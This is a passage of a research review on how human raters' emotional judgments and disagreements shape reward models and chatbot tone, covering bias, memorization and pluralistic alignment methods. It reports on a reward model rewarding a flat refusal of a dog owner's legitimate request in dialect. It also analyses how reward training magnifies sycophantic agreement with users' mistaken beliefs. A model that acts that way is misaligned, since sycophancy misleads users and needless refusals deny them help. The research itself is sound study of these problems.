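Some disagreement comes from the labeling task itself. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) identify several patterns of disagreement that an ordinary agreement score does not distinguish. They began with three people's labels for 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, then looked for similar patterns in GoEmotions and BRIGHTER, a collection of emotion ratings.

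The Hemingway raters had similar backgrounds. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026) describes them as women in their mid-20s, all native English speakers, though they had grown up in different cultural settings. The two who labeled most of the book gave the same first emotion for only 42% of passages, but each could choose up to three emotions, and they had at least one in common for 62%.

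Much of the remaining disagreement was between related emotions. When one of these raters chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual. When the first rater chose fear, the second was more likely than usual to choose anticipation, but each rater seldom chose both for the same passage. The raters seem to have treated fear and anticipation as alternative readings of a scene where something bad may be about to happen.

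Raters also differ in how many labels they use. In GoEmotions, Öhman and colleagues compared each rater with others who had labeled the same comments. Most were close to the average, but the extremes ranged from about 0.2 fewer labels per comment to 1.9 more. Even after adjusting for this, they found that some raters often combined one pair of neighboring emotions, such as joy and excitement, while keeping another pair apart. All the raters were native English speakers from India, so nationality and native language cannot explain these differences.

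Blank answers can also look like disagreement. The third Hemingway rater labeled only 184 passages and left most of the others blank, although "no emotion" was an available answer. When the researchers counted the blanks as "no emotion", the average F1 between this rater and one of the others was 0.08. It was 0.39 on the 184 passages alone. Part of this increase came from the passages themselves, since the other two raters also agreed more on them.

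How blanks are counted can also change the training data. Suppose one rater chooses fear and anticipation, a second chooses only fear, and a third leaves the passage blank. If the blank counts as "no emotion", two thirds of the raters chose fear and one third chose anticipation. If it counts as missing, all of the remaining raters chose fear and half chose anticipation.

BRIGHTER's raters scored the strength of each emotion from 0 to 3, which let the team separate disagreement about an emotion's presence from disagreement about its strength. Disagreement about presence varied widely across emotions and was about twice as high for fear or anxiety as for anger. Among raters who saw an emotion, disagreement about its strength was similar for all six emotions.

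These patterns show how raters disagree but don't prove why, and Öhman and colleagues are careful not to call them causes. A rater may use few labels because they have a strict idea of each emotion, or because adding more takes effort.

### What each view can claim

For raters within the US and the UK, the evidence favors individual differences over demographic ones. Most group averages differ by only a few tenths of a point, which supports the view that valence is largely shared. But some people consistently gave higher empathy ratings than others, so the remaining variation isn't all noise. Blank responses and labelers who applied few labels suggest that working conditions matter too, though poor conditions may not explain all of the variance left after accounting for raters and texts. The evidence has little bearing on the first-party view, since readers of every background can agree about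 a text and still misread its author.

Comparisons across countries give more support to the view that ratings carry culture and identity. Ge and colleagues found that cultural group accounted for up to a third of the variance in what people said they want from AI. That is many times the share in the examples above, but the study measured general wishes, not ratings of actual replies.

Group membership can matter in training even when it explains little of the variance in people's choices. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another prefer the warm exam reply. If the groups are the same size, membership explains only 1% of the variance. Yet with β at 0.2, a model trained on the first group's labels would give the warm reply 73% of the time, and one trained on the second group's would give it 27% of the time. But developers rarely replace one group with another. If they raised the first group's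 share of the pool from 40% to 60%, the model would give the warm reply 55% of the time instead of 45%.

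## Whether reward models absorb the raters' emotional judgments

The calculations in the exam example assume that a reward model reproduces its raters' choices exactly. But developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, then train the result on preference labels. Before that training, the language model has already learned from a vast amount of text (pretraining) which words go with praise, comfort or insult. A high score for a sympathetic reply could therefore come from the raters, from pretraining, or from another AI model if one wrote the labels. To separate these sources, researchers have to change one while holding the others fixed. Few have done so, and most of the evidence comes from examining finished reward models.

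### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined ten open reward models with high scores on RewardBench, a standard test. Each was built on a language model from Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama family. The researchers had each reward model score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or piece of a word that the model handles as a unit. There were about 256,000 such answers for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama.

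Two word lists compiled by experts provided the sentiment scores for these answers. One marks words as positive or negative, and the other rates them from −5 to 5. Positive words got higher rewards than negative ones. In eight of the ten models, the reward also rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones.

This is weak evidence of a general bias toward pleasant words, because a question about the greatest thing ever calls for a pleasant answer. The researchers therefore also asked for the worst thing ever. Negative words then got higher rewards, and on average the reward varied more steeply among them than among positive words, although only five of the ten models showed this steeper variation. When the researchers asked for the "best" thing, nine of the ten showed it among positive words. These models therefore mostly rewarded words whose valence suited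 the question.

Christian and colleagues suspect that the question developers ask raters contributes to the remaining imbalance. Developers usually ask raters to pick the better reply and seldom the worse one, which may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among unpleasant replies. The idea is plausible, but testing it would require labels from raters who were asked to pick the worse reply.

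The researchers also searched for high-scoring answers several words long. Answers stressing that the question is subjective scored well, especially for the "worst thing" question. The researchers think this pattern might reflect a general avoidance of negative sentiment. The best answers they found to that question generally scored lower than the best answers to the "best thing" question. But the Bradley-Terry formula determines only the differences between scores for replies to the same request, so scores for different questions aren't comparable, and the lower scores aren't further evidence of avoidance.

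### Comparing the scores with people's choices

The team compared the reward models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. They used Kendall's tau to measure how similar two rankings were, with 1 meaning identical orders and 0 meaning unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the users, and 0.55 between two reward models. If there are no ties, a reward model and the users put about 65% of pairs in the same order, and two reward models did so for about 78%.

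The reward models put more weight on emotional words than the website's users did. Users ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average, and five of the ten models put "Unconditional love" at the top. The models therefore shared a preference that this large group of people did not. The difference doesn't show that the models misrepresent their own raters' preferences, because the website's users saw pictures and were not the people who rated chatbot replies.

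The reward models gave some of their lowest scores to names for groups of people. "Homosexuals" was close to the bottom for one Llama-based model, and "blacks" was among the lowest-scoring words for a Gemma-based one. Christian and colleagues think this happens because such words appear disproportionately often in replies that raters rejected as unsafe. If so, the reward models would have learned which replies raters rejected but not why. When raters reject replies because they insult a group, a reward model can learn to lower its score for any mention of that group.

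### The same labels on different starting models

Two of the ten reward models came from the same developer and used the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "love" and the one built on Llama gave its highest to "freedom". Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated this difference in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using lists of words about "agency", such as success and ability, and "communion", such as family and friendship. Across 27 positively worded questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On average, the ten top-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

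The language models already differed in this way before anyone turned them into reward models. Gemma gave communion words a higher probability than Llama did, and agency words a lower one. This was true of both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions with only pretraining, so preference labels cannot be the whole cause.

The researchers then ran the experiment missing from the earlier comparison by training one reward model from a small Llama and another from a small Gemma, with identical settings and the same 77,000 preference pairs. They examined both models after every 1,000 training steps. The gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checks, and stopped changing about a third of the way through training without having closed.

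They also trained pairs of reward models on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The choice of dataset made little difference. More data narrowed the gap, but largely offsetting the effect of the starting model took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even after 100,000 comparisons, reward models that started from Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both of the others.

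The labels changed the rewards, but the starting model's influence persisted. The experiment does not show how much the raters matter, because the two datasets may reflect similar tastes and the team did not vary the raters. It also measured values more than valence. Love and freedom are both pleasant, and the models differed in which they ranked first, much as people differ in their ideal affect.

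A made-up calculation shows when such a trace would matter most. Suppose a reward model's final gap between the warm and cool exam replies is 80% what the labels imply and 20% what the starting model implies. One starting model leans toward the warm reply by 0.5 and another leans against it by the same amount. With β at 0.2, as before, the trained chatbots would give the warm reply this often:

| Labels for the warm reply | Starting model leans warm | Starting model leans cool |
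|---|---|---|
| 65% | 95% | 88% |
| 55% | 79% | 58% |

The starting model has more influence in the second row, where the raters are almost evenly split. A reward model is therefore most likely to rely on what it learned before it was trained on their ratings when people disagree about tone.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found another effect of the starting model. Reward models ranked text written by their own base model, or one from the same family, slightly higher than other reward models did. This held among reward models trained on the same preference data. The preference data also mattered, as reward models trained on labels from the Tulu project ranked Tulu's replies higher than did those trained on labels from Skywork, another developer. The base model and the preference data therefore both affect the reward, though favoring a model's writing involves much more than emotional tone.

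### Which groups the rewards match

Another approach is to check whose choices a finished reward model predicts best. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) did this with PRISM's participants in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*. For each of nine reward models, they calculated how often the model and a participant preferred the same reply, then averaged these rates within groups. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the best-matched and worst-matched groups.

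| Participants grouped by | Smallest gap among the nine models | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |

Li and colleagues suggest that religion, ethnicity and location matter most because paid raters come from a few regions. But the gap between the highest and lowest group averages tends to grow with the number of groups, and averages for small groups are unreliable. Some religions had few followers in PRISM, which alone could produce large gaps. Participants also judged replies to their own questions, so a reward model may match one group's judgments better because that group asked easier questions.

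Two of the nine models shared a base model but used different preference data, and their gaps for religion were 14.9 and 9.9 points. This suggests the preference data matter, but the two models came from different developers and may have differed in other ways.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with answers to American opinion surveys. The method scores each answer option as a reply and converts the scores into percentages. A model fits a group well if these percentages match the shares of the group that chose each option. Fit with people in general depended mainly on the model. On questions drawn from PRISM, the fit with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match.

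The order of the groups was more consistent across models. If one model fitted a group relatively well, the others usually did too, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the survey questions. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models fitted people from the American South and people with less formal education best.

This result would be strange if reward models simply copied their raters' opinions and those raters resembled the surveyed InstructGPT contractors, almost 90% of whom had a degree. The method may explain some of it. A reward model with only small differences between its scores will spread its percentages almost evenly over the options. On a yes-or-no question, it will be closer to a group that splits 55 to 45 than to one that splits 80 to 20, whichever answer each group favors. Several models could then produce similar rankings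 of the groups because some groups are more divided than others.

### Rewards for a dialect

Reward models might misjudge African American English, as emotion classifiers did in the study of tweets. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 reward models on the dialect, but measured accuracy and overall reward, not anger. The researchers took pairs of replies from RewardBench, in which one reply is known to be better, and used grammar and spelling rules to rewrite the requests and replies in the dialect. Speakers of the dialect had checked samples of the rules' output in earlier work.

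All 17 models picked the better reply less often in the dialect. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by up to 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one case, a user asked where they could have their sick dog put down. In mainstream English, the reward model gave the higher score to a reply that offered emotional support and suggested a vet, but when the replies were in the dialect, it gave the higher score to a flat refusal to help.

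The researchers also found that all 17 models scored the mainstream English version of a text higher than its machine-made dialect version, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. For pairs in which people had written both versions, mostly from social media, six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher and nine the dialect version.

The second comparison weakens the case for a general bias against the dialect. The rewriting rules can produce sentences that nobody would say, and the models may have scored those sentences lower for being awkward. But the human-written texts had no request before them, which is unusual for reward model input, so that test isn't decisive either. The drop in accuracy is harder to dismiss because both replies in a pair went through the same rules, although awkward text could also make the better reply harder to identify.

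*Rejected Dialects* offers one partial explanation, that preference datasets contain little text in the dialect. If so, the problem would come more from what raters saw than from how they felt about it. Raters who misread the dialect, or a base model that had seen little of it, could also produce the same scores.

### What reward models memorize

A reward model can predict a rater's choice because it has learned a general rule or because it has memorized that particular comparison. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two by training the same small Llama-based reward model 25 times on different subsets of the data. Each comparison was in the training data 20 times and absent five times. They defined

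memorization = average probability of the rater's choice when the comparison was in training − the same average when it was not

If a reward model gives a rater's choice a probability of 0.9 when trained on that choice and 0.4 when trained without it, the score is 0.5. A score near zero usually means that the model could have predicted the choice from other people's labels.

The team did this for about 58,000 comparisons from PRISM and 137,000 from Community, a dataset in which all the replies to a message came from the same chatbot. They then tested which of 84 features of the replies predicted memorization. These included 28 for emotion and sentiment, four for politeness and three for sycophancy, along with length and complexity. They also used the datasets' information about participants and conversations.

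Memorization was highest where participants had scored one reply far above the other. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this wasteful, because an ideal reward model would handle obvious cases with general rules and memorize the difficult ones. In PRISM, which chatbot wrote each reply mattered most. The reward models learned to recognize the styles of popular chatbots, and had to memorize the cases where a participant preferred an unpopular one. They also favored longer replies and replies that did what the user asked, even where participants had chosen otherwise.

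The clearest trace of particular raters appeared in Community, where the reward models did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education, and so had to memorize these people's choices. Almost all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment aimed at people with less schooling. They did not differ from the other participants in their English or the topics they discussed.

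This is evidence that labels from one part of a pool don't fully substitute for labels from another. It is less clear that the reward models learned a taste that less educated people share. Each subset left out only about a fifth of the data, so other people from the second round were probably still in training. A shared taste should then have helped the models predict the choices of the people left out. Those choices may have been more individual or more random, or the second round may have differed in some unrecorded way.

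The study does not single out emotion as an influence. That may be because PRISM's short replies left little room for emotion, or because the effect of tone depends on the request. The features explained between a third and two thirds of the variation in the models' performance. These results are associations, so they don't establish what the reward models respond to internally.

### Nationality in neutral conversations

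Raters might also pass on traits unrelated to the conversation. In one small test of this, researchers trained four copies of a small language model on PRISM choices, one copy each for participants from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They used about 600 comparisons per country, all from conversations for which PRISM had set no topic.

The American and British copies came to write slightly differently, with the American one using more colons, for example, and the British one more question marks. But on international opinion surveys, no copy reliably matched its own country's opinions better than those of other countries. All four were closest to American and British opinion, which suggests the original model's leanings outweighed the new labels. With so few comparisons, the test could easily have missed a weak effect. The test also used direct preference optimization,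 which has no separate reward model, and measured opinions and writing habits instead of emotional judgments.

### How a liking for agreement becomes sycophancy

Raters of any nationality may enjoy being agreed with. If they choose agreeable replies slightly too often, the reward model learns a small bonus for agreement, and training magnifies it. Suppose two replies differ only in whether they endorse a user's mistaken belief, and 52% of raters choose the one that does. The reward gap is ln(0.52 / 0.48), or 0.08. A chatbot that started equally likely to give either reply would endorse the belief 60% of the time with β at 0.2, 69% with β at 0.1, and 83% with β at 0.05.

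The same reasoning extends to many possible replies. Let q be the share of a chatbot's replies that endorse the belief. As training gets stronger (as 1/β rises), q changes at the rate

q × (1 − q) × (average reward of endorsing replies − average reward of other replies)

Sycophancy grows whenever the chatbot's replies that endorse the user's view earn more reward on average than its other replies at that point in training. This can happen even if raters never intended to reward agreement.

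A check on average rewards before training can miss the problem. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies endorse the belief. One in ten of these is skillful flattery with a reward of 1, and the rest are clumsy, with a reward of −0.2. Replies that don't endorse the belief get 0. The endorsing replies have a lower average reward (−0.08), and very light training makes them slightly rarer. But with β at 0.2, 94% of the trained chatbot's replies endorse the belief, and nearly all of those are the flattering kind. Strong training concentrates on the highest-scoring replies, so a few that raters overvalue can make endorsement more common even if raters would reject most endorsing replies.

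Who gives the label could also matter. Raters who judge replies to a stranger's request, as most InstructGPT contractors did, have little personal reason to enjoy a reply that agrees with the stranger. Users who judge replies to their own messages have more reason to enjoy agreement, and OpenAI thought user feedback had contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Users' labels may therefore be better for empathy but worse for honesty.

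The memorization study provides mixed evidence. Its three measures of sycophancy contributed little to the reward models' performance. When only the chosen reply adopted the user's framing without question, the reward models were less likely to predict that choice on unseen comparisons. In these datasets, then, they did not favor unquestioning agreement by default, but they came much closer to favoring compliance with the request by default. Users usually want compliance, but when someone asks for praise of a bad plan, rewarding it also rewards sycophancy.

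### The feelings that trained models favor

The raters' influence is hardest to find in a chatbot's own emotional tone, because that tone comes at the end of this process. In *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, He, Guo and colleagues (2024) had 36 language models write tweets about COVID-19 and abortion, then compared the emotions in them with those in real tweets by American liberals and conservatives. Almost every model was further from both groups than the groups were from each other.

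The mismatch appeared both in models with only pretraining and in models also trained to follow instructions, so preference raters cannot be its only source. However, the emotion scores came from SpanEmo, the classifier that often wrongly detected anger in the dialect study, and all these models are now several generations old.

More recent models tend to attribute too much arousal to people. In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models, in seven languages, what the person in a described situation would feel. They chose situations that seem to evoke different feelings in different cultures, such as white lanterns, which suggest mourning in East Asia but can look peaceful or festive elsewhere. At least five native speakers of each language labeled every situation with one of 14 emotions, which the researchers grouped by valence and arousal.

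The models generally chose high-arousal emotions more often than the native speakers did, and low-arousal ones less often. The models differed more from one another in valence. On the text-only questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose unpleasant, high-arousal emotions such as anger and fear 10.6 percentage points more often than the native speakers did, while GPT-4o chose pleasant, high-arousal ones 14.2 points more often. In Japanese, models chose sadness and embarrassment about 20 points less often than native speakers did.

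The size of this leaning depends partly on how the researchers classified the emotions. For instance, they counted surprise as pleasant and high in arousal, and the models predicted surprise too often when the questions included pictures. The benchmark measures the models' guesses about other people's feelings, and a chatbot's own tone may differ from those guesses.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring a model's ideal affect in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*. They told GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, a Chinese model, to imagine being a person and rate how often they would ideally like to feel each of 39 states. Each model answered 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese.

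| Average rating (highest possible: 5) | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Excited states | 4.52 | 4.12 |
| Calm states | 4.93 | 4.72 |

Prompting in English raised the ratings for both excitement and calm. If the prompt's language brought out the matching culture's ideals, English should have raised the ratings for excitement and Chinese the ratings for calm. The developer's nationality didn't predict the ratings either, since ERNIE, a Chinese model, rated excited states higher than the American GPT-4o did (4.65 and 4.00).

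A rise in every rating looks like a habit in how the scale is used, so the gap between calm and excited states is more informative. Calm states were rated 0.41 points higher than excited ones in English and 0.60 points higher in Chinese. This difference between the languages is small, but it is in the direction that affect valuation theory predicts. However, calm ratings in English were so close to the maximum that they had little room to rise. ERNIE gave calm states the top rating in all 100 of its English runs.

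Hu and colleagues blame preference training, which they think replaces cultural differences with the relentlessly positive manner of a helpful assistant. They could be right, but neither they nor Dai and colleagues compared models before and after that training. The leaning toward high arousal appeared in models from several countries, whose raters presumably differed, so it may come from training text the models share. It could also come from similar instructions to raters or from companies hiring raters through the same platforms. Tracing either pattern to raters would require training copies of one model on the same pairs of replies, with each copy using labels from a different group of people.

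## Whether a different pool or a different way of combining ratings helps

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, came close to running that experiment. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate chatbot replies to prompts about gender, including how toxic and emotionally aware each reply was. They then trained copies of seven open models on one group's ratings at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from each group.

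Changing who supplied the ratings made a modest difference. Model copies trained on women's ratings produced replies about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those from copies trained on men's. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives', with a similar gap between copies trained on White and Black participants' ratings.

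It is harder to tell which copies were better, because GPT-4o-mini scored all of them and its standards may differ from those of some users. Black participants had rated the original replies as more emotionally aware than White participants had, so a copy trained on Black participants' ratings might give replies that Black users find emotionally aware but GPT-4o-mini scores low. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the experts' backgrounds could affect their judgments too.

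### Giving a broad pool something to choose between

A varied pool of raters makes no difference if the replies they compare are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who tell a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One wants comfort that draws on their faith, and the other wants a secular reply. If the chatbot offers four secular replies, both people pick one of them, and the dataset doesn't record that they wanted different things.

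To find out how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose one of four replies to each. For most requests, three of the replies ranged from traditional to secular values, or from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests and placed the answers on the same two scales.

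People in every country varied widely. The models' English answers were almost all secular and focused on self-expression, and only 41% of people's positions fell in the region that the models' answers covered. This comparison probably overstates how much people differ, because each person's position was averaged over far fewer requests than a model's and so varied more by chance. But chance does not explain why all 21 models leaned the same way.

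The lack of variety also limits what a model can learn from ratings. Zhang and colleagues took the requests and replies from PRISM and had GPT-4o relabel them, always choosing the reply closer to one set of values, such as traditional ones. Models trained on these labels hardly changed, although the labels were as one-sided as the judge could make them and the replies came from 21 models. They then asked a single model to write four replies at once "that represent diverse values". The share of sets containing at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and models trained on the new replies beat their original versions in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same judge chose the labels and scored the results, so these figures measure whether training followed the judge's choices, not whether people liked the replies better.

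Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. The raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, so they had less reason to rush than people paid by the piece. They explained 44% of their choices. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so researchers can study how raters disagree.

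Community Alignment also seems to reward agreement with the user less than older datasets do. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to score how far each reply agreed with the user. When two replies differed on this score, raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in both Anthropic's early data and Chatbot Arena, but only 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Training would magnify these preferences for agreement, as in the earlier example of the user's mistaken belief.

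Much of that agreement was appropriate because the user was right. The datasets differed most clearly on moral or interpersonal claims that the scoring model classified as invalid. For these claims, Chatbot Arena's visitors favored the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly disfavored it. The wider pool may not be the reason, since the datasets also differed in their requests, replies and instructions. Both papers come from Meta and share several authors.

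A broad pool of raters addresses the concern about culture and identity only if the candidate replies include what different people want. In the exam example, adding raters who dislike sympathy would not help if every candidate reply opened with sympathy.

### Keeping disagreement in the labels

Developers can also keep the same raters and stop discarding their disagreements. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of preparing the same toxicity ratings for training. The table shows how much each lowered the toxicity of the trained models' replies.

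| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than majority voting. Requiring full agreement did poorly partly because it discarded the roughly 85% of replies on which raters disagreed. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer because both reduce the ratings to one per reply. If three people rate a reply's toxicity 1, 1 and 5, the majority rating is 1 and the average is about 2.3. Averaging lets one strongly offended person move the label, which helps when the goal is to reduce offense. For warmth, moving the label toward the minority's view is less clearly an improvement.

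A soft label records the split directly. For the exam replies, it would be 0.65 for the warm one, and the reward model would minimize

−0.65 × ln P(warm preferred) − 0.35 × ln P(cool preferred)

The best reward gap is again 0.62, the same as if each rater's label had been entered separately. Soft labels therefore avoid the exaggeration that majority voting caused in that example, but they don't otherwise help the smaller group. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Jury Learning* that a soft label shows how many people disagree but not who they are. Soft labels also keep careless answers along with sincere ones, which is why *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends checking for real preferences first.

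Most comparisons have only one rater and so no split to record. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to fill this gap by having a language model, Llama 3 70B, vote ten times on each pair. They turned the votes into a margin:

margin = |votes for A − n/2| / (n/2)

With ten votes, a 5–5 split gives a margin of 0, a 7–3 split gives 0.4 and a unanimous vote gives 1. Training then uses the loss ln(1 + exp(−(gap − margin))), where the gap is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two replies. The model therefore has to score two replies further apart when nearly everyone would agree on which is better.

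On questions with more than one good answer, the margins raised the correlation between the reward model's predictions and human estimates from 0.57 to 0.63. On questions with a single correct answer, the correlation stayed at 0.80. But the test had only 150 pairs, and the human estimates came from three people guessing how ten others would vote, so the study did not measure actual disagreement. Ten votes from one model may also vary for reasons unrelated to how people differ.

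### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues' method lets a developer decide explicitly whose judgments count. They train a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new text. The developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women. The system draws matching raters at random, predicts their labels and combines them. It repeats the draw many times and takes the median result. In the exam example, a jury with equal seats for the two groups would favor the warm reply by 55% to 45%, compared with 65% to 35% in the original pool.

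The system models individuals, so it can predict different ratings for people in the same group. Its predictions of individual toxicity ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gave everyone the same prediction. This fits the evidence that people's own past ratings predict their judgments much better than demographics do.

Using jury learning, eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for a toxicity classifier, and their choices changed 14% of its decisions. The juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White raters in the original dataset and 31.5 times the share of non-binary raters. The second figure implies that non-binary people made up at most about 3% of the original raters, so a model's predictions of a few people's tastes may have stood in for a whole group. Jury learning accommodates the view that raters' identities matter,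 but it moves the decision about whose ratings count from the recruiter to the moderator.

### Rewards with a spread

A pooled reward also does not reflect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the reward model's input leaves out something that affects the ratings, such as who the rater was, standard training ranks replies by the Borda count described in the opening section.

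Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information takes 1 point of benefit from each of these users and gives each low-income user 10 points. If 80% of users come from high-income families, the average benefit of mentioning the grant is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, yet 80% of the votes go against it. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't show how strongly a person prefers one answer. Borda counts also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences to influence the result.

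Their remedy replaces each reply's single score with a range of possible scores. In one version, each reply has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ converts a number to a probability using the bell curve. Suppose the warm exam reply has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, because some people love it and others find it presumptuous. The cool reply has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula then gives the warm reply a 65% chance of winning, as in the original pool.

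A cautious developer can now compare the replies' low scores instead of their averages. At the tenth percentile, the warm reply scores −0.9 and the cool one −0.2, so the chatbot gives the cool reply. This protects people who would strongly dislike the sympathy but disappoints a majority who would have liked it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on Anthropic's early data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they combined the two sets without labeling them, the model attributed much more of the variation to information missing from its input. A standard reward model favored harmful answers to 25% of trick prompts, and scoring replies cautiously cut this to 13%. However, the hidden difference in this test was between two sets of instructions, not two kinds of people.

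The spread can be hard to estimate. Comparisons alone do not determine the means and standard deviations in this kind of model, because doubling all of them leaves every predicted vote unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding rough labels of quality, such as good, normal or bad. A bell curve may also be the wrong shape. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that repeated ratings of the same reply often form separate clusters, as they would if one group liked effusive sympathy and another disliked it.

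A distributional reward can reveal that people disagree about a reply, but the cause could be culture, tiredness or a confusing instruction.

### Separate rewards for the two groups

If developers know which group each rater belongs to, they can fit a separate reward to each group. In the exam example, the two rewards have gaps of 1.39 and −0.85, and developers still have to decide how to use the two rewards.

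| How developers use the ratings | Warm replies | Larger group prefers the reply it gets | Smaller group prefers the reply it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all labels | 96% | 77% | 32% |
| Average the two rewards by group size | 97% | 78% | 31% |
| Average them with equal weight | 79% | 68% | 38% |
| Maximize the worse-off group's reward | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Train a separate chatbot for each group | 99.9% and 1.4% | 80% | 69% |

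These figures all come from the same training settings as before. The last two columns show how often a member of each group would choose the reply they got over the other one.

Fitting separate rewards achieves almost nothing if developers then average them by group size. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes conditions under which maximizing the average reward across types of user gives the best single chatbot. But "best" there means the highest total, and in this example the smaller group does slightly worse than with pooled labels. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly warns that methods designed for diversity can still produce one target for everyone.

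Maximizing the worse-off group's reward, as MaxMin-RLHF does, looks fairer, but the result depends on what counts as zero for each group. The Bradley-Terry model determines only the difference between two rewards, so someone has to choose those zeros before comparing the groups. The table sets each group's average over the two replies to zero. If the cool reply counted as zero for both groups instead, the smaller group would always be the worse off, and the chatbot would give the warm reply only 1.4% of the time.

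Only separate chatbots give most members of both groups what they want. Personalization takes this further by fitting a reward to each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a method that keeps this affordable by giving everyone the same few basic rewards in different proportions:

reward for person n = w₁ × V₁ + w₂ × V₂ + … + wₖ × Vₖ

V₁ might favor comfort and V₂ brevity, and each person's weights add up to 1. For a new person, the system then needs to learn only a few weights instead of a whole reward model. The paper uses the personal rewards as a pool of potential jurors, so that a changing jury can guide one model.

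Personalization comes closest to satisfying the first-party view, provided the ratings come from the person who will receive the replies. It also fits the view that culture matters, without assuming that anyone is typical of their culture. However, if valence is largely the same across people, personalization uses data to model individual differences that are mostly noise.

### Asking a model to imitate a group

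Recruiting people from many groups is expensive, so some researchers ask language models to answer as members of those groups. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) builds imaginary people from demographic statistics, includes several perspectives within each group, and combines the predicted answers into an estimate for the whole population.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested whether such imitations resemble the real groups. They had 23 open models rate the offensiveness of comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets, with and without a demographic profile in the prompt. They then scored how closely the models' answers matched the spread of real ratings from each group, with 1 as a perfect match.

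Without a profile, the models matched White, college-educated raters best. For models trained to follow instructions, adding a profile made little difference on average, but it improved the match with White raters and men and worsened it with Black raters, Asian raters and women. The declines were largest for offensiveness. Asking a model to answer as a Black person lowered its match with Black raters by 0.074, and asking it to answer as a Black woman lowered its match with Black women by 0.087.

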